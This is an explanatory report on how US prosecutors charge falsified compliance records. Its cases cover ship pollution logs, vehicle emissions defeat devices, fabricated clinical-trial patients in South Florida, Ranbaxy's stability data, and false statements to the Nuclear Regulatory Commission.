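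The pollution behind a false-record case can happen far from the country that prosecutes it. In September and October 2021 the tanker *Clipper Saturn* discharged oily water while anchored near Lomé, in Togo, and its record book omitted the discharges. The title of the Justice Department's *Shipping Company Fined $1.5 Million for Oil Record Book Offense* indicates that the owner was fined for the record book. In another case, the Greek company Eurobulk admitted one offence under the ship-pollution Act and one of falsifying records. Both took place during a single port call at Corpus Christi, Texas, in April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Foreign operator of bulk carrier convicted for concealment of pollution*.

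One false book can therefore support more than one charge. The two companies that operated the tanker *P/S Dream* pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and an offence under the Act, and paid $2 million. The captain went to prison for eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge*.

These cases are weak evidence that prosecutors prefer to charge lies, because they usually can't charge the discharge itself. Most would probably never have reached an American court if the crew had recorded what they did. In cases against foreign ships, convictions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships are usually for having a false record in port, so anyone who counts cases by statute can mistake them for pollution convictions.

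### Volkswagen and other manufacturers

A car maker can't sell a model in the United States until EPA certifies that it meets the emissions limits, and the agency relies heavily on the maker's own tests. The test car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected this pattern. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some diesel models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. As at El Reno, the readings were accurate but didn't represent normal operation.

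Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three charges: conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents; and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and agreed to another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. American courts sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

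None of the three corporate charges was for excess nitrogen oxide emissions alone. Title II of the Clean Air Act, which covers vehicles, lists prohibited acts and civil remedies but no criminal penalties, as Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) points out. Selling a car that exceeds emissions limits is a civil violation, so a criminal case against the maker has to rest on deception or on some other law.

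Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary, misled EPA without special software. Over more than ten years, it imported and sold more than 105,000 vehicles and engines using misleading or made-up emissions figures. Myskow and Sorg (2026), in *Trump's EPA Claims Strong Enforcement. But the Data Tells a Different Story*, report that EPA's own testing exposed the fraud and that the company then pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $1.6 billion.

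### Tampering with vehicles after sale

Owners of diesel trucks sometimes pay a workshop to remove the emissions controls, because this can improve power and mileage. The truck's onboard diagnostic system would then detect the missing parts, warn the driver and perhaps reduce the truck's speed. To prevent that, the workshop also reprograms the diagnostic system. The EPA estimated in 2020 that the controls had been removed from about 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over a decade.

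Removing the emissions controls is a civil violation under Title II of the Clean Air Act, so prosecutors based their criminal cases on the reprogramming of the diagnostic system. Section 113(c)(2)(C) makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained or followed" under the Act, and they argued that the diagnostic system was such a device. They used a reporting offence to prosecute conduct whose main harm was pollution.

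Tracy Coiteux, who owned a car repair business in Washington State, challenged this reading after a jury convicted her of eleven felonies in 2024. Her lawyers argued that a diagnostic system checks whether the emissions equipment is working and doesn't measure emissions, so it isn't a monitoring device under the Act. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*, they also argued that the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to maintain the system. CBS News reported that the EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo, finding "multiple respects" in which the law did require maintenance, because Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use as well as when new.

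Arnold & Porter call the prosecution theory novel and write that the government had maintained for decades that modifying emissions systems was not a crime. CBS News, however, describes the defence argument as new and untested. The statute can be read either way, and a ruling from the appeals court would have been useful.

On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostic devices in motor vehicles. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors in a memo to drop pending cases too. By February they were dismissing more than a dozen, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Coiteux's case ended on March 2, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed all twelve tampering counts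 at the government's request. The *Order of Dismissal* (2026) was with prejudice, which means prosecutors can't bring those counts again.

Ten days later a court in Washington, D.C., ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company. In July, President Trump pardoned nine people convicted in tampering cases. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists their offences, which ranged from a case involving at least 13 trucks at one logistics company to one involving more than 250,000 defeat devices, the parts or software that disable emissions controls. One of the nine, Matt Geouge, kept selling the devices after a 2015 warning from EPA.

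Civil enforcement was always the usual route, and it remains available. From fiscal year 2020 through 2023, when tampering was a national priority for EPA, the agency completed 189 defeat-device cases. Only 17 were criminal, according to the National Law Review, and they led to a total of 54 months in prison. The policy change therefore affects a small share of enforcement, though it removes the threat of prison from the rest.

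Under the new policy, prosecutors can still charge smuggling or other crimes connected with tampering, and an appeals court upheld one conviction in February 2026 after a defendant failed to raise the Clean Air Act argument. Faking an official emissions test can also still lead to prison. Francisco Olivas ran a mobile business in Arizona that fitted hidden simulators to customers' vehicles, drove them through the state test and then removed the devices. The Justice Department lists his offence under section 113(c)(2)(A), the false-statement paragraph, not the tampering paragraph. He pleaded guilty eight days before the policy change, and in June 2026, five months after it, a court sentenced him to five months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

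Olivas is only one defendant, but prosecutors continued his case while dropping others. Under the current policy, a mechanic can go to prison for faking a truck's emissions test result but risks a civil penalty for permanently disabling its emissions controls.

That was still the position in July 2026. The law itself has not changed, as Will Humble of the Arizona Public Health Association told Reichley (2026) in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*. A later president could therefore reverse the policy. The National Law Review adds that prosecutors have five years to bring charges for these offences, so the next administration could prosecute tampering that takes place under this one.

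## Drug cases: fabricated trial data and false manufacturing records

Most false reports in the environmental cases went to a government agency, but a clinic that invents trial data sends it first to the drug company paying for the trial. Prosecutors usually charge the clinic's staff with defrauding that company. When a manufacturer lies to the FDA about its factory, prosecutors rely on the false-statement and drug laws. Both kinds of case are rare compared with the rest of the FDA's criminal work, which mostly involves stolen, counterfeit and unapproved products.

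### How clinics in Florida invented patients

Drug companies pay outside clinics to run trials, and a clinic can earn more by enrolling more patients. If a clinic invents a patient, it receives the same payment as for a real one and spends almost nothing on treatment.

Tellus Clinical Research, in Miami, ran trials of drugs for opioid dependency, irritable bowel syndrome and diabetic kidney disease. Its project manager, Duniel Tejeda, admitted falsifying data to make it appear that people were taking part in trials when they were not, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Study Coordinator Sentenced in Scheme to Falsify Clinical Drug Trial Data*. The Miami Herald's *Miami prosecutors lose medical fraud case* reports that the indictment also accused Tellus staff of enrolling ineligible people and using the details of friends and relatives to create false patient profiles. According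 to Indest's *Jury Finds Miami Clinical Drug Trial Company Not Guilty*, the indictment dated the fraud to 2013–2016 and alleged that a company sponsoring a trial noticed irregular patterns in the data and told the FDA.

Unlimited Medical Research, also in Miami, conducted a trial of an asthma drug for children aged four to eleven. Yvelice Villaman Bencosme, the doctor in charge, and Lisett Raventos, the site director, falsified records to show that children had come to scheduled visits, taken the drug and received cheques for taking part. The Justice Department's *Medical Doctor and Study Coordinator Sentenced to Prison* quotes the judge's view that the scheme could have affected the treatment of children with asthma across the country.

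AMB Research Center was testing a drug for diarrhoea associated with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Miguel Montalvo Villa, its co-owner and chief executive, and Ivette Portela Martinez, who handled its pharmacy and data entry, listed people as patients without their knowledge. They falsified hundreds of pages of documents and entered the results in the trial's databases. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Medical Clinic Owner and Pharmacy Technician Sentenced to Prison*, nobody fully took part in the trial, but Montalvo Villa submitted invoices for $277,920.

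The owners of A&R Research Group, Angela Baquero and Ricardo Acuna, enrolled ineligible people in two asthma trials and submitted data for others who weren't participating. The Justice Department's *Medical Clinic Owners and Clinical Investigator Plead Guilty* lists made-up case histories, breathing tests and heart scans among the false records.

The most recent case is against staff at Pines Care Research Center in Pembroke Pines. In June 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Jaynier Moya, the doctor who co-owned the clinic, and two research coordinators. They charged a third coordinator separately. They alleged that from 2019 or earlier the four had used identity documents from people who never joined a trial to fabricate records of doses and test results. The Justice Department's *Doctor and Staff Charged with Falsifying Data in Clinical Drug Trials* says all four were charged with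 conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and the three indicted together were also charged with three counts of wire fraud. *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reported on November 23, 2026 that a Florida doctor and several research-centre employees had been convicted. These are probably the Pines Care defendants, since the description fits them.

The Justice Department has announced these sentences for staff at the other four clinics.

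| Clinic | Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellus | Eduardo Navarro, nurse practitioner | Conspiracy (plea) | 46 months |
| Tellus | Nayade Varona, assistant study coordinator | Conspiracy (plea) | 30 months |
| Tellus | Duniel Tejeda, project manager | Conspiracy (plea) | 30 months |
| Unlimited Medical | Yvelice Villaman Bencosme, doctor | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud (plea) | 63 months |
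| Unlimited Medical | Lisett Raventos, site director | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud (plea) | 30 months |
| AMB | Miguel Montalvo Villa, co-owner | Wire fraud, conspiracy and a false statement to the FDA (trial) | 71 months |
| AMB | Ivette Portela Martinez, pharmacy technician | Wire fraud and conspiracy (trial) | 46 months |
| A&R | Matthew Teltser, doctor | False statements to the FDA (plea) | 36 months |
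| A&R | Angela Baquero and Ricardo Acuna, owners | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud (plea) | $312,458 in restitution and the same in forfeiture |

All five clinics were in South Florida, and all the cases went to the same federal court district. Either this kind of fraud is unusually common around Miami, or investigators there have become good at finding it. The cases are consistent with both explanations, so they are poor evidence of how often clinics elsewhere invent patients.

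### Why prosecutors charge wire fraud

A clinic that invents patients commits a fairly ordinary fraud on its client, because the drug company pays for data about real people and gets fabricated data. The Justice Department's *Two Florida Medical Study Coordinators Plead Guilty* reports that two Tellus coordinators admitted in their plea agreements that they had agreed to defraud clients paying for trial work. The invoices show the payment the clinic was trying to obtain, and the electronic transfer of data or money meets the "wire" requirement of wire fraud.

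Wire fraud also has a much longer maximum sentence than the drug-law felony, 20 years rather than three. Four of the eight prison sentences in the table are longer than three years, so a judge could not have imposed them for a single drug-law count. Prosecutors can charge conspiracy to commit wire fraud under a section of Title 18 that has the same maximum as the fraud itself, and the Pines Care defendants faced that 20-year maximum. The A&R owners faced only five years, presumably because prosecutors used the general conspiracy section. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend longer terms as the victim's loss grows, and a court can order the defendants to repay the loss. For Navarro and Varona, the repayment was $2,134,503, according to the Justice Department's *Clinical Researchers Sentenced in Connection with Scheme to Falsify Drug Trial Data*.

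Another weakness of the drug law is that courts have disagreed about whether its record-keeping offence covers investigators, the doctors who run trials. In *United States v. Smith* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the statute did not put the record-keeping duty on investigators. In *United States v. Garfinkel* (1994) and *United States v. Palazzo* (2009), two other appeals courts held that investigators could be prosecuted. Prosecutors can avoid the question by charging wire fraud.

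The clinic cases are therefore weak evidence about licensing crimes. To convict, the jury has to find that the defendants cheated a company for money, but not that the false data could have influenced the FDA's decision on the drug. The same charge would apply even if no licence were involved. For example, FDA's *Criminal Case Activity* describes the owner of a consumer-products laboratory who tested products on fewer people than customers had paid for. The owner received 60 months in prison, which is in the same range as the sentences for the clinic owners and doctors.

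These cases also provide little evidence about whether prosecutors prefer to charge the false report or the underlying violation. When a clinic invents a patient, nobody takes the drug or suffers a side effect. The clinic has broken the trial's protocol, but only by failing to do the work, so prosecutors have no separate injury or pollution to charge.

Wire fraud fits less well when the drug company itself lies. A company that invented its own results to win approval would be deceiving the FDA, which isn't its customer. Prosecutors could still charge false statements under section 1001. To charge wire fraud, they would probably have to show that the company was also trying to get money from someone, such as investors or health insurers.

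### Lies to FDA inspectors

Some of the Florida defendants committed offences against the regulator, usually when an inspector came to check the trial. Montalvo Villa told an FDA investigator in February 2018 that the trial doctor had obtained informed consent from every AMB patient, according to the Justice Department's *Miami Medical Clinic Owner and Pharmacist Convicted for Clinical Trial Fraud Scheme*. Teltser claimed to have been present at every patient visit in the two A&R asthma trials. Olga Torres, a co-owner of Unlimited Medical, pleaded guilty to obstructing a 2017 FDA inspection, according to BioWorld's *Another guilty plea in trial data fraud scheme* (2022).

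The Tellus trial in May 2023 produced only one conviction, for lying to an FDA investigator. Three former colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified for the government. After nine days of deliberation, the jury acquitted the chief executive, Fidalgis Font, and a study coordinator, Julio Lopez. Font's lawyer had described Font as a landlord who supplied the building and some services but had no part in the trials. The jury also cleared the doctor, Martin Valdes, of conspiracy, fraud and money laundering, but convicted him of falsely telling the investigator that he had physically examined every participant in one trial. A fraud conviction required proof that each defendant had knowingly joined the scheme, while the false statement charge required proof that Valdes had told one investigator something he knew was untrue.

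The Miami Herald called this a "minor" count, and its five-year maximum sentence fits that description. But the doctor at A&R who lied to the FDA went to prison for 36 months. The Justice Department's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* reports only restitution and forfeiture for the two owners, who had falsified the data.

### Ranbaxy's false stability tests

The best-known case of falsified manufacturing data involves Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and another $350 million to settle civil claims, many of them over drugs that government health programmes had paid for. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee, had reported the company to the authorities. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

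Four of the seven counts were for false statements to the FDA. A manufacturer has to store samples of a drug at a set temperature and test them at intervals to establish how long the drug lasts. In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, Ranbaxy gave false dates for these tests on antibiotics from its factory at Dewas. It ran some tests weeks or months later than it reported, and ran others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. It also kept samples in a refrigerator before testing them, which could make a drug look more stable than it was.

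The other three counts, under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, were for selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud or mislead, and for failing to tell the FDA in time about batches that did not meet their specifications. The adulterated drugs came from a different factory, at Paonta Sahib, and included an acne medicine and an epilepsy medicine. A drug is legally adulterated if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the pills. Those rules cover testing and record-keeping, so an adulteration count can rest partly on bad records.

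Most of the counts in the Ranbaxy case were about information rather than bad drugs. Four of the seven were for false statements, and prosecutors also charged a failure to report. The false-statement counts concerned different products from the adulteration counts, so one set was not simply a substitute for the other.

Prosecutors also combined a false statement with an underlying violation in a smaller case. The owner and chief executive of a drug manufacturer falsely told the FDA that the company's new water system had met its acceptance criteria, while contaminated products were reaching children's hospitals. The executive was sentenced to 37 months, according to the FDA. This appears to be the case of the Florida company Pharmatech, whose former chief executive pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to defraud the agency and to distributing adulterated drugs.

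### How often falsified data leads to an FDA criminal case

The FDA keeps a public list of announcements, mostly from the Justice Department, about cases involving its criminal investigators. The list has 89 entries for 2024 and 50 for 2025. The table puts each entry in one category, based on the main subject of its title. Some titles are ambiguous, and another reader might categorize a few of them differently. "Diversion" means moving genuine medicines into illegal channels, and "misbranded" means sold with false or inadequate labelling.

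| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved, counterfeit, misbranded or adulterated drugs and devices | 29 | 17 | 46 (33%) |
| Diversion, illegal prescribing and drug trafficking | 20 | 14 | 34 (24%) |
| Health workers stealing or tampering with medicines | 19 | 10 | 29 (21%) |
| Food | 9 | 0 | 9 (6%) |
| Falsified data, or lies to the FDA or other federal investigators | 4 | 2 | 6 (4%) |
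| Other, such as billing fraud, securities fraud and policy announcements | 8 | 7 | 15 (11%) |

Six of the 139 entries involve falsified data or lies to investigators, and none of the six is about a clinical trial. Five are about one company, Magellan Diagnostics, because the list has separate entries for pleas and sentences. Magellan concealed a malfunction that made its blood lead tests read too low, affecting an estimated tens of thousands of children and other patients. The company had to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million in compensation. The sixth is about a pharmacy chief executive who lied to federal investigators.

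The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some titles don't mention the deception. The entry on Kimberly-Clark is about adulterated surgical gowns, but an employee had run fraudulent tests on the gowns to avoid notifying the FDA of a change to them. Two more entries concern an employee of Aesculap Implant Systems who forged FDA clearances for a surgical drill and a sterilisation container. The list also omits the A&R guilty pleas of March 2025, although the FDA's Miami office investigated that case. Counting the three entries above and adding the A&R pleas would bring the total to ten out of 140, or about 7%.

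Earlier years are broadly similar. FDA's *DOJ Press releases at OCI (Prior Years)* includes six announcements about clinical trials out of roughly 137 in 2022, and the current list includes three in 2023. There seems to be no published breakdown by type of crime to check these figures against. FDA's *Upholding Public Trust* gives only overall totals for fiscal year 2024, which were more than 166 arrests and 142 convictions.

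The claim that prosecutors mostly charge lies about compliance is therefore wrong for FDA cases as a whole. But most of these defendants, like the polluters who never had a permit, were not part of a self-reporting system. A nurse who replaces fentanyl with saline doesn't file safety data with the FDA, and neither does someone who sells fake Botox.

The pattern is nearly reversed among established device makers. The 2025 list includes criminal cases connected with Magellan, Kimberly-Clark and Aesculap, all involving deception about a device or its FDA clearance. Yet the government based its cases against Kimberly-Clark and Aesculap on adulterated products rather than false statements. Three companies are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but they suggest that charges understate the deception in device cases, as Uhlmann found for pollution cases.

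### The Justice Department's 2025 reorganisation

The Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch, part of the Civil Division, prosecuted the Tellus, Unlimited Medical, AMB and A&R cases. Lynch (2025), in *US Justice Department unit for drug and food safety cases being disbanded*, reported that the administration was closing the branch, which then had about 215 staff, including lawyers and law enforcement agents. Its criminal work moved to the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which set up a Health and Safety Unit with 23 prosecutors on November 30, 2025. The cut was smaller than the difference between 215 and 23, because the old branch also did civil work and some of its prosecutors went to a separate consumer-fraud unit.

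The new unit has continued the clinical-trial cases. Andrew Crawford and Brianna Gardner, the trial attorneys who handled the A&R pleas for the old branch, also brought the Pines Care charges. The Justice Department credits the unit with charging four people and convicting four in 2025, but the unit existed for only the last month of that year, so those figures are weak evidence of its future output.

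The FDA's list had 44% fewer entries in 2025 than in 2024. The drop was larger after April, the month of Lynch's report. Entries fell from 26 to 20 for January to April, and from 63 to 30 for May to December. The timing fits the reorganisation, but much of the list consists of cases against nurses, smugglers and traffickers that local US attorneys' offices can bring without a specialist unit in Washington. The list also omits some cases, such as the A&R pleas, so it is an unreliable measure of how many there were.

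The reorganisation may have more effect on which cases prosecutors choose. An executive order of May 2025 discourages strict-liability prosecutions, which don't require proof of intent, and tells prosecutors to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. Hogan Lovells' *Branching off* expects the new unit to concentrate on knowing and fraudulent conduct, which would favour cases about invented data over cases that involve only dirty factories. Staff cuts at the FDA could work against this, because investigators need time and expertise to show that a trial record is false. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) warns that the cuts may weaken the agency's support for complex criminal cases and push the Justice Department further towards charges outside the drug law, including claims that a company defrauded the government.

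## Nuclear cases: inspection records and statements to the regulator

The United States prosecutes too few people over nuclear safety for anyone to calculate a meaningful rate for any offence. Nearly all the recent cases involve false records or statements, so the claim that prosecutors charge people for lying fits nuclear law better than pollution or drug law. However, most people who falsify a nuclear record never face a criminal charge.

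### Investigations and referrals to prosecutors

The NRC can't bring criminal charges, but federal criminal investigators in its Office of Investigations look into suspected wilful wrongdoing and can refer a case to the Justice Department. They treat an allegation as substantiated if the evidence shows that someone broke a rule deliberately or with careless disregard for it.

In fiscal year 2016 the NRC's Office of Investigations closed 114 investigations and substantiated wrongdoing in 41. It referred all 41 to the Justice Department, but its *Office of Investigations Annual Report FY 2016* (2017) describes only one guilty plea. In fiscal year 2014 the office substantiated 36 cases out of 121, according to the NRC (2015), and referred all 36. Referral followed automatically from a finding of wrongdoing in those years, so it meant little beyond the finding itself. By 2019 the office reported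 referring its "most significant" cases instead of all of them.

In the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report FY 2019* (2020), Andy Shuttleworth, then the office's director, reviewed twenty years of its work. Investigators substantiated a violation in about 30% of their investigations. Those cases contributed to roughly $11 million in civil penalties, 59 orders banning people from NRC-licensed work, and three orders revoking or terminating a licence. Shuttleworth didn't say how many cases were prosecuted, but wrote that those prosecutors accepted were typically about false information. Some involved immediate safety risks, but he wrote that "the act of lying to the NRC" was primarily what led to prosecution.

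That is the closest thing to an official endorsement of the claim in any of the three industries, but it is one official's summary and is not supported by a count.

From fiscal year 2022 through 2025, the NRC's Office of Investigations closed 184 investigations. Its annual reports for those years describe two criminal matters, with three defendants, and both involved false documents. The *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* also mentions a prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act without naming the defendant, but this is probably the conclusion of one of those two cases. The reports describe only selected investigations, so they may leave out other prosecutions.

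The NRC also reports less about results than it used to. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) notes that the 2025 report and the three before it omit the number of substantiated cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #39* had already criticized the office for judging itself by how quickly it closed cases rather than by arrests or convictions.

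### Davis-Besse

The best-documented prosecution began with a corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran. Control rods move in and out of the reactor through nozzles in the lid, or vessel head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and leave acid deposits that corrode the steel.

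In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC sent operators a bulletin asking about the nozzles in their own reactors. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in early 2002, and argued that earlier inspections showed the reactor was safe until then.

The company made this case in letters of September 4, October 17, October 30 and November 1, and in meetings and calls. The letters made the earlier inspections look much more complete than they had been. Boric acid deposits had covered part of the head, so inspectors could not see some of the nozzles. NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to close by December 31, but accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

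When workers finally inspected the head, they found five cracked nozzles and a football-sized cavity, according to the law blog post *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010). Only a thin stainless-steel lining at the bottom of the cavity held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

In January 2006, prosecutors announced a five-count indictment of three men: David Geisen, an engineering manager; Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had helped draft the letters. Every count was for concealing facts from the NRC or making false statements to it. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) describes Siemaszko as the whistleblower in the case. A fourth man, the design engineer Prasoon Goyal, entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors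 hold back charges as long as the accused keeps its terms.

FirstEnergy made a similar agreement. According to Corporate Crime Reporter (2006), the company admitted that its employees, acting on its behalf, had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The company agreed to pay $28 million, of which $4.3 million went to community projects and other costs. No court convicted the company, although EHS Today calls the whole sum a fine.

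A jury in Toledo convicted Geisen on three counts under section 1001 in October 2007 and acquitted Cook. The judge sentenced Geisen to four months of home confinement, three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko was tried separately, and the deciding issue was whether he had meant to deceive. A second jury convicted him in 2008, also on three counts under section 1001, and he received three years' probation.

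Both men appealed and lost in July 2010. One of the three Sixth Circuit judges dissented in part in *United States v. Geisen* (2010). The dispute was partly over an instruction that allowed the jury to convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. His lawyers argued that the instruction could make it a crime for a manager to prepare poorly for a meeting with regulators. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

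The NRC's tribunal reached a different result on much the same evidence. The agency had banned Geisen from the industry for five years, and the NRC (2006) told the tribunal that its case and the criminal one rested on "almost identical" misstatements. In 2009 a majority of the tribunal cancelled the ban because NRC staff had not proved that Geisen knew the statements were false. The staff had to meet only the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. The results most likely differed because the jury could rely on deliberate ignorance, while the tribunal looked for actual knowledge. So even in the leading nuclear case, it was arguable whether the defendant had lied or had failed to check.

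### Whether prosecutors could have charged the corrosion

The case of the damaged head involved safety breaches as well as false letters. The NRC documented ten apparent violations connected with the damage. The plant's licence conditions prohibited running with a leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, and NRC rules required the operator to find and correct conditions that threatened safety. In 2005 the agency proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million against FirstEnergy for violations including the leak and inaccurate information.

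Prosecutors could in principle have brought a criminal charge under the Atomic Energy Act, but they would have had to show that particular people knew they were breaking the Commission's safety rules. Staff knew about the boric acid on the head, but this did not prove that they knew about a leaking crack or a hole in the steel underneath. Someone who had knowingly ignored the plant's procedures for acid deposits might have been easier to charge, but without the cavity, a criminal case based on dirty equipment and a delayed clean-up would have been weak.

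For the charges over the letters, prosecutors needed to prove only what the defendants knew about past inspections, and the plant had records and videos of those inspections. At Davis-Besse, the government punished the breach through civil penalties and the lie through criminal law. This split doesn't show that the corrosion was legal or that prosecutors considered it unimportant.

### Other convictions for false nuclear records

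False information is also central to the smaller cases. The table covers five since 2013. Details of the first four come from the NRC's annual reports, the Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced* and Power Magazine's *Former Nuclear Plant Supervisor Sentenced for Falsifying Records*.

| Case | What the defendants falsified | Convicted under | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point plant, New York | A chemistry manager's tests of diesel fuel for emergency generators | Atomic Energy Act | 18 months' probation; $500 fine |
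| Chicago Bridge & Iron, reactor construction | A weld inspector's own qualifications | Atomic Energy Act | 36 months' probation; $29,385 restitution |
| APINDE, Hawaii | The radiation safety officer's qualifications in a licence application | Atomic Energy Act | Two years' probation, including six months' home confinement |
| Mistras, equipment testing | Calibration certificates for devices that detect structural defects | Section 1001 | Industry bans of five and two years for the two defendants |
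| Hunters Point shipyard, California | Soil samples and the forms that went with them | Section 1519 | Eight months in prison for each of two defendants |

Three of the five cases ended in convictions under the Atomic Energy Act, so counting convictions by statute could miss that these cases were about false information. In the APINDE case, prosecutors also charged a false statement, obstruction and bank fraud, but the defendant pleaded guilty to one count under the Act, according to the NRC.

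Mistras tested equipment at nuclear plants, including critical parts inside reactors, using devices that needed calibration every year. Marcial Amaro, who was responsible for the calibration, and an engineer named Ramos created numerous false certificates. The company sent 15 of them to plant owners, a total of 29 times. As with the water laboratories, one testing firm's false records affected several licence holders.

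Hunters Point is a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, where the Navy once cleaned ships exposed to atomic bomb tests. It hired Tetra Tech EC to find and remove radioactive soil so that the city could build housing there. Two supervisors, Stephen Rolfe and Justin Hubbard, had clean soil substituted for soil from the areas they were supposed to test. The laboratory accurately measured the samples it received, but they were the wrong samples, as the water samples had been in the El Reno case.

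The supervisors were sentenced to prison in 2018 for falsifying records. Prosecutors would have had difficulty charging them with leaving contaminated soil in the ground, because the swap had removed the measurements that could have proved it. EPA later found signs of falsification or other unreliable data in at least 90% of the survey areas it reviewed in two parts of the site, so the Navy had to test again. The NRC, which had licensed Tetra Tech to handle radioactive material, had proposed a $7,000 penalty in 2016. In 2025, the company reached a $97 million civil settlement with the federal government.

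Prosecutors have brought similar cases for decades. The NRC sent the industry *Information Notice No. 85-97* (1985) to publicise the jail term of a contractor's employee who had falsified weld inspections. Law360's *Nuclear Plant Worker Admits Falsifying Records* reports a worker's guilty plea to falsifying 200 inspection and measurement reports at a reactor under construction in Tennessee. Gregory Croon, the NRC's own senior resident inspector at the North Anna plant in Virginia, pleaded guilty in 2021 to making false statements in NRC inspection reports, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Senior Resident Inspector Found Guilty of Making False Statements*.

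### Rounds and inspections that never happened

Plant workers sometimes sign for a routine check they didn't make. This is probably the simplest nuclear reporting offence to prove, since door records or cameras can show where the worker was, but it usually doesn't lead to a prosecution.

At the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana, seven people deliberately skipped hourly fire rounds and falsified the logs. A supervisor who had information about this deliberately failed to correct it. The company, Entergy, went to mediation with the NRC, and in April 2016 the agency issued a confirmatory order, which makes the promises in a settlement legally binding. At Diablo Canyon in California, a firefighter confessed to signing for inspections of the seals that stop fire spreading between rooms. The 2016 annual report describes the case but mentions no criminal charge.

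In a more recent case, a security training manager at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey falsified records of testing and maintenance on the guards' guns. In January 2022 the plant's licence holder accepted a $50,000 civil penalty, and the manager received a notice of violation, according to the NRC. A notice of violation is a formal finding that someone broke the rules, and carries no fine or prison term by itself.

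Lying can still make the civil penalty worse. A radiation technician at Vermont Yankee failed to check night-shift workers for radiation exposure for eight months in 2016 and falsified the safety records. AP's *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017) reports that the NRC considered the violation low-level but raised its severity because the deception was deliberate. The technician no longer worked for the company by then. In other cases the worker resigned or the employer fired them. Losing the job may be the heaviest punishment for someone whose skills are specific to nuclear plants.

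People sometimes sign false records without intending to deceive. According to the NRC's 2025 report, investigators examined allegations that reactor operator trainees had signed for watches they had not completed. They did not substantiate deliberate falsification, but found widespread misunderstanding of the rules. A signature is good evidence of who made a claim, but it may be poor evidence of what the signer thought they were claiming if the form is unclear.

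The NRC's usual penalty for serious violations of all kinds is mild. In 2024 the agency took 73 "escalated" actions, its category for the more significant violations. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, 54 were notices without a fine and 14 were notices with proposed fines totalling $188,000. Only one was an order banning someone from the industry. The 2025 total was almost the same, at 71, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

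### Forged certificates in South Korea and inspection records in Japan

South Korea brought far more prosecutions over falsified nuclear records. In November 2012 its state-run nuclear operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. The following May, the regulator found altered test reports for safety-related control cables, some of which had failed tests simulating an accident. The government shut down reactors to replace the cables. By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of the operator.

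Not all of the 100 were charged with forging documents. The investigation grew to include bribery and other corruption in the supply of parts, and the former chief executive's case was about bribes. The total is therefore a poor measure of how harshly South Korea punishes the falsification of safety records alone.

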